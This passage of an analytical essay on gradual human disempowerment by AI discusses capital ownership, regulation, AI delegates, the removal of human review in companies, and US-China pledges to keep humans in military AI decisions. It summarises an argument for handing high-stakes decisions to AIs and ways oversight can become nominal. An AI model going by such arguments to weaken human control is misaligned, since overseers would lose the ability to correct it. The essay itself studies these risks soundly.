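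Hila's model is purely conceptual and assumes the order of the payoffs without testing it with data or a simulation. Its formal part also treats an AI's reliability as given, although developers can improve it. Users in the model choose their own strategies, but in practice an employer often chooses for its staff. The model leaves out third parties harmed by someone else's delegation, such as a person refused a loan because a bank delegated carelessly. It also has institutions set their rules from outside the game, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that profit from AI to influence those rules.

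### Owners and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument unconvincing as stated, because people who lose their wages can still receive income from capital, as retirees already do. If people own the AI companies, they can spend the profits on what they want and replace managers who ignore them.

Ownership may give people less control than this suggests. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical corporate board that rejects its AI's advice and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. The board would still have real influence, but using it to overrule the AI would be expensive.

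Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The comparison is not decisive, since an investor today can buy a small share of almost every listed company, including new ones. A more serious problem is that many people own little or no capital and would again depend on the state, this time for a share of the profits. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might feel forced to become full-time activists, because lobbying for larger payments would be their only way to get ahead.

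Voters could also require human review, tax AI or limit what it may own. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

This seems too pessimistic about rules in general. Rich countries have kept child labour bans and workplace safety standards for generations, although both cost employers money. However, employers and governments still needed workers throughout that time, so these examples do not show what would happen if that need disappeared.

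*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in gradual scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. AI has improved quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but their conclusion depends on AI continuing to improve until people are unnecessary in most roles. If progress stopped earlier, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

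### AI delegates and a preference for people

Another objection is that AI could represent people instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and keep up with machine competitors. 80,000 Hours includes among its reasons not to worry the hope that advanced AI will help solve the problem. Delegates would help most where people lose influence because they lack time or understanding. For example, a tenant's delegate could read a 200-page contract in seconds and object to a clause the tenant would have missed.

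But even a loyal delegate might not free its client from competitive pressure. In the example of the two companies, each delegate would advise its client to drop review, since that pays more whatever the other company does. Delegates might do better if they could negotiate agreements and check that both sides kept them. Even then, they could not replace the bargaining power people have when they are needed. However well a delegate presents a worker's demands, the employer has less reason to accept them if a strike would not disrupt anything. People would also have to be able to tell whether their delegate was serving them, which is the same problem of checking a more capable machine.

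People may also insist on human decisions even when AI would decide better. Many still watch human chess players although programs are far stronger. In the review example, human review would become profitable if customers paid just over 50 cents more per decision. They would also need to know that the review was real, since a company could charge the extra and have its staff approve everything without checking. This preference is therefore likely to protect people more in jobs where customers can see their work, such as teaching, than in hidden ones, such as checking loan decisions.

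In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that are aligned, coherent, well tested, and willing to change their priorities in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control.

Humans would exercise rule-setting influence by choosing a successor carefully, perhaps for the last important time. But companies and governments that fear falling behind competitors may hand over decisions before anyone has done the testing.

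### Pressure in both directions

Some organisations are already removing human review. Meta is replacing moderators with AI, and many programmers let coding agents act without asking for approval. The programmers' choice shows that convenience can be enough reason to give up review, even without pressure from a competitor.

The law is slowly countering this pressure. In the review example, the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores may increase the share of the harm that a company bears, and the AI Act will require human oversight of some systems from December 2027. Neither guarantees that reviewers will catch more errors.

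Military competition is harder to restrain, because no court can reliably make a powerful state pay for the harm it causes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and that failing to adopt them would look irresponsible. The South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 that the United States had used AI more extensively in the Iran conflict than in any previous war. One system, Palantir's Maven, analysed data from many sources and recommended operations. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

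Governments have tried to agree on limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Limits are comparatively easy to agree on for nuclear weapons, because decisions to use them are extremely rare and neither side saves much money by automating those decisions.

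According to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

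Suppose a general approves an air campaign and an AI system then selects 1,000 targets without further review. The campaign would satisfy the narrower version, since a human was involved in launching it, but would violate the broader one if each target counts as a military decision. Even the broader version requires only involvement, so an officer who approved each target after a two-second glance might satisfy it.

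Neither the United States nor China has explained how their agreement on military AI will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Both had declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Even a vague agreement can give officials in both countries an argument against removing people from decisions and make it more embarrassing to do so openly. Both governments also have a selfish reason to support it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each state might insist on human control of its rivals' weapons, because this could make everyone safer than unchecked AI would.

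However, each government would have to know whether the other was keeping its promise. From outside, a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a careful officer can look the same as one who approves everything. The two militaries could share their approval procedures or let observers attend exercises, but either could change its software after the observers left.
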